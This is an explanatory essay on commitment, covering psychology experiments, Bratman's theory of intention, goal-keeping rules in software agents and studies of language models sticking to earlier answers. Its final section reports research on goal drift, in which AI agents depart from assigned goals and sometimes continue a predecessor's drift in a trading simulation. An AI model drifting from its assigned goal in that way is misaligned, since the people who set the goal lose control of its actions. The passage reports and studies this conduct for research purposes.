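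### Whether a sudden switch and a slow build-up can both be true

Holton and colleagues argue that deliberating and implementing are not entirely separate phases, because people who had stopped weighing their options would be unable to abandon a goal when they needed to. Their results count against a threshold after which evidence has no influence, but they don't rule out a sudden change that leaves some flexibility.

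One reason is that averaging can hide sudden switches, as it did with the rats. Suppose someone fills ten nets and commits to each one all at once, to the first when it is 10% full, to the second when it is 20% full, and so on. Averaged over the ten nets, her commitment rises steadily from 10% to 100%, so she looks like someone who becomes a little more attached with every crab. Researchers could check for this by estimating the moment of commitment separately for each net, as Luo and colleagues did for each trial. This would be difficult from choices alone, because people needed only about seven turns to fill a net, but recordings of brain activity might help.

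The fishing task also has no gap between deciding and acting, which is where the Rubicon model places the change. A person who chooses crab has it in her net immediately, so any effect of deciding can't be separated from the effect of having made progress. An experimenter could create a gap by having people choose a catch, wait a minute and then see new offers before anything goes into the net. If they already resisted switching more than people who had not yet chosen, progress could not be the reason.

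The click task has the opposite limitation. Each trial ends within about a second of the rat's decision, and the rat makes no progress towards anything in that time, so the task can reveal a sudden switch but not a slow increase in attachment afterwards.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Evidence could build up gradually, weighing could end quite suddenly, and the person could then become more protective of her choice as she got further with it. In the night-shift example, the share of bookkeepers who gave up might be 40% the day before deciding, 20% the day after, 12% a year later and 5% after two years. No experiment has yet followed the same decision through all these stages, so this combination is a reasonable guess.

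It is also uncertain how much we can learn from any of these tasks about a goal that takes years. Luo and colleagues limit their claim to decisions that take from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Their rats had to judge which side had more clicks, a question of fact, and wanted water whatever the answer was, whereas the bookkeeper has to settle what she wants. People and animals in the waiting tasks were committed for at most 30 seconds, and a net took a little over a minute to fill.

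Over such short periods, activity in the brain can continue until the task is done. The bookkeeper sleeps, goes on holiday and spends whole days without thinking about nursing, so her commitment has to be stored in memory and take effect again when she needs it, which none of these experiments required. Of the three, the fishing task is the most like her situation because it involves progress, temptation and the loss of earlier work, but her alternatives aren't shown to her every ten seconds.

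A long pursuit also contains many short decisions. Every evening the bookkeeper chooses between her anatomy notes and the television. A quick switch like the one in the rats' brains might settle that choice in a second or two, while her attachment to nursing grows over months. If so, the rats' switch is more like her sitting down to study than her decision to become a nurse.

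## How commitment differs from strong desire and from obeying an order

The bookkeeper's decision to become a nurse has to guide her for three years. The American philosopher Michael Bratman has worked out in detail what an intention does over such a period. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intending as a state of mind in its own right, not a kind of desire. His account of what follows a decision is much like the one in Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's paper on the Rubicon, published the same year. But Heckhausen and Gollwitzer asked how people think once they have decided, while Bratman also asked when it is *reasonable* to stick to a decision.

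### What an intention does

On Bratman's account, an intention does four things that even a very strong desire need not do:

- It settles a question. Once the bookkeeper intends to apply to college, she has stopped wondering whether to.
- It resists reconsideration. She won't normally reopen the question unless something relevant changes.
- It rules out incompatible options. If she intends to be at college every morning, she can't sensibly also intend to be at the office then.
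- It makes her plan. She has to work out how to pay the fees, because otherwise she can't carry out the intention.

In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman says that he might want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both. He can rationally want both, but intending to do both would be irrational because no workable plan could include them.

He also describes a case of trying to do something without intending to do it. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. Hitting the target in either game earns a reward, but the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. Aiming at both targets is sensible because it improves his chance of hitting one. Intending to hit both would not be sensible, so he must be trying to hit each target without intending to hit it. The bookkeeper could likewise apply to two colleges knowing that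 she can attend only one. Her hard work on an application would not by itself show whether she was committed to that college.

Intentions also shape later thinking. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he intends to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. He chooses between them based on his desires, but his intentions have already required him to find a way to the airport and ruled out the limousine.

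Bratman gives two reasons why people need intentions about the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. Thinking takes time, so people can do only so much of it at the moment of action. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. For example, Bratman's wife can meet him at the airport only if he doesn't keep changing his flight.

### When it is reasonable not to think again

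Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement based on what a person knows so far. On that view, she has no reason to stick to the intention once her information changes. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading because it leaves out the time and effort needed to think again.

Suppose a woman on her way to the theatre learns of a string quartet concert that same evening. In invented numbers, she would enjoy the concert 5 points more, but the trouble of comparing the two, checking for tickets and ringing the friend she has arranged to meet would take away 8 points. She does better by going to the theatre, even though she would choose the concert if she stopped to think. Bratman holds that it is often reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have dropped on reflection, and he treats this as central to the commitment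 that intentions involve.

But she can't know the concert is worth 5 points more without doing the thinking she is trying to avoid. Bratman replies that people seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate and instead rely on habits, which might include thinking again when a price doubles but ignoring smaller surprises. He considers it reasonable to follow a habit on a particular evening if it serves the person well enough in the long run.

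The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) compares this to the moral theory that people should follow whichever rules have the best results overall. Both face the objection that a habit that is good on the whole can still lead to a mistake in a particular case, and its past success doesn't obviously make that mistake reasonable. Hinchman (2017) also asks why the person who acts should defer to an earlier decision that she would now reject. He answers that forming an intention involves expecting to be "swept along" by a story in which she understands herself as taking part. But expecting to be swept along does not clearly give her a reason to allow it.

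In Bratman's account, someone who intends to do something normally leaves the question of whether to do it closed, but she can still judge it fairly if she reopens it. When Nenkov and Gollwitzer made students reopen the question, those who had already decided became more committed. Commitment as psychologists measure it therefore seems to include a bias that Bratman's account does not require and that he does not defend.

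### Resolutions and temptation

Some intentions have to last through a change in what a person wants. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023) discusses Bratman's example of Ann, who enjoys reading after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and a book to several beers and no book. But every evening, after the first beer, she briefly prefers to have a second.

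The philosopher Richard Holton (not the Holton of the fishing-net experiment) argues that temptation often works by changing people's judgement. After one beer, Ann craves another and also thinks that having it would be best, so she can't rely on her judgement to stop her. Holton's solution is a *resolution*, which combines Ann's intention to stop at one beer with a second intention not to let herself be deflected from the first.

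Alida Liberman objects that whatever tempts Ann to give up one of these intentions should tempt her to give up the other as well. She proposes that a resolution combines an intention with a *desire* not to reconsider it. She thinks this desire can survive temptation because people also want to be people who carry out their plans. Bruxvoort doubts that the desire is any safer, since temptation makes some reasons stand out and the wish to be reliable may count for little at the time. She adds that keeping every resolution is not an effective way to live. For example, a runner who never departs from her training plan is likely to injure herself. Bruxvoort advises developing a character that isn't tempted.

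If-then plans offer another solution. If Ann has planned "If I finish my first beer, then I will ask for the bill", she may raise her hand for the bill before she has started to weigh a second beer, so she doesn't have to argue herself out of a changed judgement. However, this requires a temptation with a predictable cue, like an empty glass. The bookkeeper can't list in advance everything that might tempt her away from nursing over three years.

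### Whether desire can explain all of this

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that human intentions are just desires combined with suitable beliefs. On his account, the bookkeeper intends to become a nurse if:

1. she wants to become one
2. she believes that a situation will arise, such as applications opening in January, in which doing something would make it more likely
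3. once she believed that the situation had arisen, the desire and belief would cause her to start doing it without further practical reasoning.

The force behind an action equals the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the chance of satisfying it. This is close to the expectancy-value formula that the Rubicon model was meant to improve on.

Sinhababu then explains Bratman's observations without a separate state of intention. People plan because a desire directs their attention to whatever might satisfy it. They avoid incompatible plans because of what they believe they will do. Someone who believes he will be in the library at noon won't plan to be elsewhere, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then. He sees little to explain about reconsideration, since people leave most of their beliefs and attitudes alone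 until something prompts them to think again.

Sinhababu's account is most convincing when it explains why intentions fail. In one example, Susie has decided to break up with Robert, who steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead with her. When she sees him, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new, because the sight of him strengthens her desire to stay with him. Bratman says that people tend not to reconsider their intentions without new information. Sinhababu can explain why some intentions hold and others don't, because on his account a stable intention is made of a stable desire.

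Michael Ridge defends a similar theory but adds a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu objects that someone with this desire would keep watching herself for signs of deliberation. But the bookkeeper normally just stops thinking about whether to be a nurse. The objection has less force against Liberman's similar proposal, because people keeping a resolution often do watch themselves.

Sinhababu's reduction challenges the idea that commitment is something beyond desire and belief, but it leaves room for the transition in the Rubicon model. His third condition requires the desire to cause action without further reasoning. An undecided bookkeeper with an equally strong desire and the same beliefs would fail that condition, and Sinhababu accepts that she would need another step of practical reasoning to form an intention. Something therefore changes when she decides, even if only desires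 and beliefs are involved.

A stronger version of the objection is that the bookkeeper sticks with nursing because she still wants it most, or because working out an alternative is too much trouble. To test this, researchers need options that are easy to compare and equally attractive.

### Two restaurants at the same distance

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, used conditions close to these. Fifty students at Zhejiang University used the arrow keys to steer a hungry figure around a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Each map had two restaurants equally far from the start, and the students had to reach either one in as few steps as possible. The instructions did not mention commitment. The students knew that at every step the figure had a 10% chance of drifting to a nearby square instead of going where they sent it.

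The tenth and last trial was the important one. As soon as a student moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure one square back the other way. A figure that had been five steps from each restaurant was now six from the one the student had chosen and four from the other. None of the students suspected that this drift was deliberate.

Cheng and colleagues compared the students with a program that chose the move with the highest expected reward at each step, regardless of where it had been heading. After the setback, 35 of the 50 students (70%) still went to their original restaurant, while the program did so in none of 50 runs.

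By chance, a few drifts on earlier trials had a similar effect. When a drift left the restaurants equally far away, the students went to the original one in 30 of 41 trials, and the program did so in 26 of 52. When a drift left the original restaurant farther away, the students still chose it in 12 of 14 trials, and the program never did. Students who had taken more steps before revealing their choice were also more likely to stick to it. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that longer deliberation produces stronger commitment.

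#### Avoiding the path that leaves a choice

In another experiment, 20 students came to a crossroads formed by barriers. From there, one path led to only one restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. Neither path was longer, and the reward-maximising program showed no preference. The students' choices depended on how far they had travelled first:

| Steps before the crossroads | Students choosing the path to a single restaurant |
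|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

The first two figures do not differ reliably from 50%. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered repeat online with 31 people. They chose the path to a single restaurant 64% of the time when the crossroads came after four steps, but 34% of the time when it came immediately. Another 30 people saw the same barriers with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths left both restaurants within reach. They showed no reliable preference, which makes it unlikely that people simply liked the look of one path.

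The effect was much smaller in the repeat, but the reversal is striking. People who had just started kept their options open, while people who had already moved a few steps closed them, although neither group gained anything in distance. This fits the Rubicon model better than persistence after a setback does, because nothing had gone wrong and people had no chosen course to defend against bad news.

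At the end of the original crossroads experiment, a deliberate push left the figure equally far from both restaurants, and 19 of the 20 students carried on to their first choice. The program did so in 11 of 20 runs. This is weaker evidence of commitment than the result after the earlier setback, because the students' first choice was no farther away than the alternative.

The last experiment was like the game Pac-Man. Two dots were always on the screen, and whenever a player reached one, a new one appeared. The 20 students who played chose the old dot more often than the new one when both were equally far away. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, they still chose it 17% of the time if it was old, but only 4% if it was new. They also set off sooner towards old dots, after an average of 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for new ones.

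Cheng and colleagues think the students had committed themselves to the next dot before reaching the current one. But the old dot had been on the screen throughout the previous journey, so the students had more time to work out how to reach it. Committing to a goal that far ahead may also develop fairly late. *The development of commitment* reports on 50 Chinese children. The six-year-olds committed themselves to partly completed plans, but the five-year-olds did not. Children with better control of their attention were more likely to commit.

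#### How much of this is saved effort

The people in these experiments may have stuck to their plans because making a new one takes effort. The program could calculate without effort, so beating it rules out only the crudest theory of desire, in which a person reconsiders everything at each step. Neither Sinhababu nor anyone else needs to believe that people do this.

Cheng and colleagues accept that saved effort probably explains part of what they found, but give reasons to doubt it explains everything. Some of the maps had no barriers at all, so finding a new route took little thought. They also cite a 2022 study by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children aged four to six saw cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Both groups tended to stick with the deed they had chosen even when it turned out to cost more than the other. And if people wanted to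 save effort at the crossroads, they should have preferred the path to a single restaurant from the start, but in the online repeat they avoided it.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Counting squares is easy, but a student who expects random drifts may not bother to recount after each one, especially when a mistake adds only two steps. Researchers could test this by keeping the distance to each restaurant on the screen. If 70% of people still went to the farther one, failure to recount would be a poor explanation.

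Cheng and colleagues prefer another explanation, that even when people are alone, they act so that an observer could tell what they are doing. Being predictable helps people hunt or work together, and they may carry the habit into solitary tasks. A follow-up study found that people persisted more when somebody was watching. But the 2023 experiments were not designed to test this idea, and people who are being watched might persist just to avoid looking indecisive.

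### Writing commitment into a program

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, built the imagined observer into a program. It first moves towards both restaurants while estimating which one an onlooker would think it was heading for. When one restaurant leads by more than 8 percentage points, for example at 55% to 45%, the program picks a restaurant at random with those probabilities. From then on it gives the other restaurant no value and adds a reward for moves that make its destination obvious.

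The researchers fitted two of the program's settings to people's choices at the crossroads, and the program then reproduced people's growing preference for the path to a single restaurant. With the same settings, it returned to its original restaurant after a setback in 90% of runs, compared with 95% of people and 55% of runs without the commitment rule. This close match to people is a fair success, since the researchers had not fitted the program to the setback trials. The program also reverses the order of the Rubicon model, because it starts moving before it has a goal and then commits to one based partly on its own movements.

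A defender of the desire theory could still say that desire explains this program's behaviour. After committing, it still maximises expected reward, but only one restaurant is worth anything. On this view, commitment is a sudden change in what an agent wants. People seem to be different, since they often go on wanting what they have turned down, as students do when they study but would rather be somewhere else. But a few steps across a grid can't show whether someone has lost interest in the other restaurant or still wants to go there and is ignoring that desire.

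#### Rules for dropping a goal

Computer scientists had been building commitment into software for decades before this. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) sketched a design for an agent with limited time to think, in which one of the main purposes of a plan is to limit further reasoning. This work helped start a tradition of *belief-desire-intention* agents, programs that keep separate records of what they treat as true, the outcomes they favor and the actions they are committed to.

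Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined commitment in formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent has a *persistent goal* if it believes that something is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. They also allowed a goal to depend on a reason, and the agent can drop such a goal when it no longer believes the reason holds.

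In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three degrees of commitment by when an agent gives up. A robot with a parcel to deliver shows the difference:

| Commitment | It believes the parcel has arrived | It believes no route is open | The delivery is no longer one of its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| Single-minded | Stops | Stops | Carries on |
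| Open-minded | Stops | Stops | Stops |

These rules specify when an agent should give up, but not how often it should reconsider. David Kinny and Georgeff tested that the same year in a simulated world where opportunities to score points appeared and vanished. *Bold* agents finished a plan before reconsidering, while *cautious* ones reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones when it changed fast.

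Suppose a journey takes ten steps and planning takes as long as one step. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 11 units of time, while a cautious agent that plans before every step needs 20. If the prize vanishes after 15 units, only the bold agent gets it. But if the prize vanishes after two units, the bold agent keeps walking for another nine and gets nothing. Bratman's habits of reconsideration involve the same trade-off, so how committed a sensible agent should be depends partly on its surroundings.

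#### Commitment or its outline

Whether such a program is really committed depends on what one thinks an intention is. Bratman defines intention by its function, so if a program settles on goals, filters out incompatible options, plans the means and resists reconsideration, his definition gives no obvious reason to deny that it has intentions. Even Sinhababu, who thinks human intentions consist of desire and belief, accepts that one could build artificial intelligences with intentions of Bratman's kind.

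A rule for dropping goals explains only part of commitment. Any program that repeats an operation until it succeeds or runs out of options, such as one trying to send a document to a printer, satisfies the rule for single-minded commitment. But the printing program has no competing goals for the rule to hold in check. The definition of a persistent goal also specifies *when* an agent will stop without explaining what keeps it going until then. The rule is better seen as an outline of commitment, and a fuller design could give the agent several goals, limited time and a way to notice when a plan should be reconsidered.

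Bratman suspects that people and programs need different treatment. A designer can build in the habits of reconsideration that work best overall without worrying about an occasional bad result, whereas a person can notice that following a good habit is the wrong choice in a particular case. This contrast holds only for programs designed without the ability to examine their own habits.

### Goals set by someone else

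Robots and most employees get their goals from other people, as did many of the subjects in experiments on volition. Ach's subjects produced rhymes because he told them to. In Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's first experiment, the women did about as much planning for their stories when the experimenter had assigned the pictures as when they had chosen them. If commitment always had to begin with weighing one's own wishes, much of this research would not be about commitment.

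Psychologists who studied goals at work disagreed for years about whether people perform worse when someone else sets their goal. Gary Latham had repeatedly found that people did as well with assigned goals as with goals they had helped to set, while Miriam Erez had found that they did worse with assigned goals. Latham and Erez settled much of the dispute by designing four experiments together, with Edwin Locke as a go-between. In *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988), the three traced most of the difference in results to how experimenters had assigned the goal. Erez's experimenters had stated it curtly, while Latham's had been supportive and given a reason for it. When people heard a reason, an assigned goal worked about as well as one they had helped to set.

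This suggests that people can become committed to a goal they did not choose. It does not show that they can become committed without deciding anything, because someone who hears a good reason for a goal may quietly decide to take it on.

Researchers usually measure goal commitment by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "It wouldn't take much to make me abandon this goal", where agreement indicates lower commitment. An employee may not answer honestly if she thinks her manager will see the form. A less direct method is to ask what she is aiming for. If her manager wants 50 invoices a day and she is aiming for 40, she has not taken on the goal, even if her other answers suggest commitment.

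#### Complying, accepting and making a goal one's own

Suppose the bookkeeper's boss tells her to finish the annual accounts by Friday. She might *comply*, working on the accounts only to stay out of trouble. She might *accept* the goal, treating the deadline as settled and moving a dentist's appointment to meet it, but only because it is her job. Or she might make the goal *her own*, because she has come to care about getting the accounts right.

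All three can look the same on Wednesday afternoon. They come apart when the circumstances change:

| Her attitude | Her manager stops checking | Her manager cancels the task |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | She stops | She stops |
| Accepting | She carries on | She stops |
| Making it her own | She carries on | She wants to carry on |

Commitment requires accepting a goal, but not making it one's own. The bookkeeper who accepts the goal is committed to finishing the accounts, even though she would gladly drop them if her manager changed his mind. Cohen and Levesque allowed a committed goal to depend on a reason, which in her case is the manager's wish. The employee who merely complies may also be committed, but to keeping her job rather than to finishing the accounts.

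She need not like the task either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who reluctantly does something out of duty may deny wanting to do it. Philosophers commonly reply that she has no appetite for it but still wants it in the sense that moves people to act. That reply preserves the link between intention and desire, but if "wanting" covers everything a person is set on doing, wanting no longer explains why she is set on doing it.

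A person who accepts someone else's goal is still responsible for what follows. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He doesn't want to harm anyone and is only doing his job, but he intentionally poisons the people in the house.

### Marks of commitment

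These arguments and experiments suggest five marks of commitment. The marks describe what an agent does, so we can look for them in machines, including language models, as well as in people. Below, we test each mark on a habit (cycling to college every morning), a thermostat set to 20 degrees, and a reluctant employee who has accepted the task of finishing the accounts by Friday.

1. *The agent has closed a question that was open to it.* The employee has, if she could have refused or done the work half-heartedly. The cyclist settled the question long ago, and the habit now runs without it. The thermostat never had a question to settle, because its owner chose the temperature.

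2. *New considerations affect it less than they would have done before.* When a colleague invites the employee to a long lunch, she hardly considers it, though she might have gone if she had not yet taken on the accounts. A habit also withstands new considerations, but mostly because the cyclist isn't thinking about them. If the owner turns the thermostat down to 18, it switches to the new target at once.

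3. *It rules out options that conflict with the goal.* The employee won't promise to spend Thursday on something else. A habit can conflict with a plan without the person noticing, as when the cyclist sets off for college on a morning when she meant to go to the dentist. A thermostat will go on heating a room while an air conditioner cools it.

4. *It finds other means when the usual ones fail.* If the accounting software breaks down, the employee looks for a spreadsheet. The habit of cycling offers no help when the bicycle has a puncture, and the student has to fall back on her intention to get to college. When the boiler fails, the thermostat just keeps calling for heat.

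5. *It can reopen the question when there is good enough reason.* An employee who discovers that the accounts conceal a fraud can refuse to finish them. The cyclist can stop and think too, but she then has to interrupt the habit, which may return the next morning. The thermostat will hold the room at 20 degrees after everyone has moved out.

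## Whether a language model that follows instructions becomes committed

A *language model* is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, mostly by people, and then train it further to follow instructions. When a user asks it to summarise a contract, the conversation so far, including the request, is the model's *context*, and the summary is its continuation of that text.

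In the Rubicon model, commitment begins when a person who has been weighing her wishes settles on one. When a user asks a language model for a summary, the user has already made that choice. The language model has no obvious competing wish, such as to translate a poem instead, and it starts on the summary at once. It may therefore begin in the phase after the decision, without having made a decision itself.

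The reluctant employee did not choose her task either, but she became committed when she took it on. The nearest thing to a Rubicon in a language model would therefore be when it accepts or declines a task.

### Accepting or declining a task

Language models sometimes decline tasks, usually because their developers have trained them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Anthropic has also tested which tasks its model Claude Opus 4 picks when it has a choice. It reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) that the model avoided tasks that could contribute to real harm and favoured creative and helpful ones.

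These tests measure something like desirability, the first thing a person considers before crossing the Rubicon. They don't show whether accepting a task changes anything. A spam filter also accepts some messages and rejects others without being committed to any of them.

A better test would compare a model just before and just after it accepts a task. Researchers could find two tasks that a model picks equally often, have it accept one in writing, and then offer a slightly better task before it starts work. In half the runs, they would delete the written acceptance from the context. If the model switched less often when the acceptance remained, then the acceptance would have affected its choice. Researchers have run a similar experiment with answers to factual questions.

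### Standing by an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave language models two possible latitudes for a town and asked which was right. They then asked for a final answer, usually after adding advice attributed to a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. In some runs, the first answer stayed in the context. In others, the researchers replaced it with "xx". Because the context is the model's only record of a conversation, this removed every trace of the first answer, which researchers cannot do with a human subject.

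Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the town. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

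In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying.

The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer was another model's. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Weighing evidence can't easily explain this, because another model's answer is a second opinion and should have counted for more than Gemma's own, which draws on the same knowledge Gemma uses to answer again. Gemma's behaviour fits the second mark of commitment, resistance to new considerations, but only when the first answer counted as its own.

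Gemma also gave way too easily when contradicted. Suppose it is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. An ideal reasoner would lower its confidence to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

and keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it to about 37%, and it would switch. Even with the answer visible, opposing advice had about twice the proper effect once the researchers had allowed for the boost from seeing it. A bookkeeper like this would never question nursing on her own, but might leave the course because a stranger on the bus recommended accountancy.

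#### Answers that the model never gave

If a visible answer has this effect because the model chose it, a forged answer should have less effect. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested forged answers with 78 moral dilemmas and eight models. They first recorded which position each model favoured on a seven-point scale. In a new conversation, they planted a different position and attributed it to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. They counted the model as committed if it then gave the planted position a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured. In the three models most open to this, the rates were:

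| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |

Much of the effect came from the word "your". Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the planted position in 35.8% of trials when the sentence included that word and in 10.0% when it included neither "your" nor "Note that". GPT-4o showed the effect only when the sentence included both.

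Most newer models resisted a planted "previous answer". GPT-5.4 accepted it 12% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max 42%, so findings from GPT-4o or Gemma 3 may not hold for later models. Newer models aren't necessarily less committed, though, because the planted position was one they had not favoured, and a model that rejected it was sticking to the judgement it would have made anyway.

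Wang and Koch then argued for the original position to see whether the models that had adopted the planted one would defend it. Seven models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. The counterargument therefore succeeded in most cases in seven of the eight models, although the paper's discussion describes it as succeeding in only a minority of cases. The researchers also restated the planted position next to the counterargument, so the models may have kept it because of the reminder as much as any attachment to it.

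#### What changes inside the model

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked for the internal effect of an earlier answer in 22 models whose workings are open to inspection. He put a question such as "Is chess a sport?" in the context, wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and asked a different question about chess. The influence of the first answer on the second is what he calls the *coupling*:

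coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "Yes" to the chance of "No". If a model has a 60% chance of saying that chess is mainly a hobby when its first answer was "Yes", and a 40% chance when it was "No", the coupling is 0.41 − (−0.41), or about 0.8. If the first answer made no difference, the coupling would be zero.

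A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Armstrong found that a "Yes" shifted these numbers in a similar pattern whatever the question was about. When he removed this pattern, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, whereas removing a random pattern usually left most of it. The first answer therefore leaves an identifiable internal state that affects what comes next, which a defender of AI commitment can cite as evidence.

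However, Armstrong wrote the models' answers in this experiment, so the models had not chosen anything. The comparison shows that the word in the model's turn matters, but not that it matters *because* it is the model's own. Testing this would require putting the same word in someone else's turn. The state's effect also varied. In one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the developer's opening instructions reversed the effect of the components that read the state.

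### Rating a choice more highly after making it

People tend to like an option slightly more once they have chosen it. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. In a memory test, the models attributed good features to the chosen option more than to the rejected one. The gap was 0.321 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.120 for GPT-4o and 0.057 for DeepSeek-R1.

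Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models learn this from texts that usually give reasons in favour of whatever someone chose. They trained the models further on 2,500 examples in which the same feature sometimes belonged to a chosen option and sometimes to a rejected one. The gap fell to 0.010 in GPT-4o and became slightly negative in GPT-4o-mini, and the models did about as well as before on a standard test of social bias. So in these models the bias looks like a writing pattern that developers can remove, not something a model needs in order to finish what it starts.

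#### The Putin essays

According to dissonance theory, people change their attitudes to match their actions mainly when they believe they acted freely. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for GPT-4o. The team included Harvard social psychologist Mahzarin Banaji and Eddie Harmon-Jones, who has long studied dissonance in people.

In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, it rated Putin as a leader, with instructions to ignore the essay and give its true view. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay. The second study had 900 runs. In half of them, GPT-4o was told that it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful. In the other half, it was told which kind to write.

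The ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays differed by 4.18 standard deviations with the nominal choice and by 3.23 without it. GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, which could explain the larger difference, so Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays. Adjusting for quality did not reduce the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

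They also stress that these effects are far larger than in people, but that comparison is misleading. The standard deviation here measures how much one model varies between runs, not how much people differ from each other. Because GPT-4o gives similar ratings each time, even a modest shift produces a very large effect. It is more telling that about three quarters of the gap appeared even when the model was given no choice, whereas people who write an essay under orders usually change their attitudes very little.

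Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a language model does depends on its context, so an experiment can't rule out the influence of context as a rival explanation. In the preprint of their critique, they add that an essay shifts GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. They also point out that apparently irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they offer new data against the critics' experiment.

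If ratings shift no matter who wrote the essay, dissonance doesn't explain the main effect. But this doesn't explain why the effect grew when the prompt offered a choice. The critics' point about irrelevant details might, since "you can freely choose" is also a detail of the prompt. Researchers could test this by comparing many ways of offering a choice with many unrelated changes of wording. If only the offers increased the effect, the increase would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of phrasing. For now, Gemma's bias toward its own answers is better evidence that ownership matters, because it disappeared entirely when the answer belonged to another model.

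### Keeping to a goal during a long task

All these experiments concern answers and opinions. Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal *goal drift*. Goal drift is relevant to the third mark of commitment, ruling out options that conflict with the goal.

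*Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift by putting agents in situations with competing goals, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). All the agents tended to drift more when a task was long and required them to adapt, and when something in the task pushed them towards another goal.

More recent agents keep to their goals better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents traded shares for a hedge fund and had to maximise its profit. They mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, and had its record in their context, they often continued the drift.

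An employee who takes over half-finished accounts from a careless colleague would normally check them against her instructions. The trading agents also had instructions, but they often followed the record instead. This looks more like continuing whatever course the context describes than like commitment to a goal. An observer can't distinguish the two behaviors when the record agrees with the goal, as it usually does.

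Even perfect persistence would be weaker evidence of commitment in a language model agent than in a person. The bookkeeper's intention has to last through nights and holidays when nothing reminds her of it, while an agent's instructions normally stay in its context as it works. Researchers could delete the instructions after the agent has made a plan and taken a few steps. If it then resisted temptations as well as before, its own plan would be keeping it on task, as an intention does for a person.

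The fourth mark of commitment is finding another method when the first one fails. Agents that write software routinely do this, but a printing program can too, so this mark is weak evidence on its own. The fifth mark is reopening the question for good reason. Gemma reopened questions too readily, often on advice that was only mildly reliable.

### When an answer is settled
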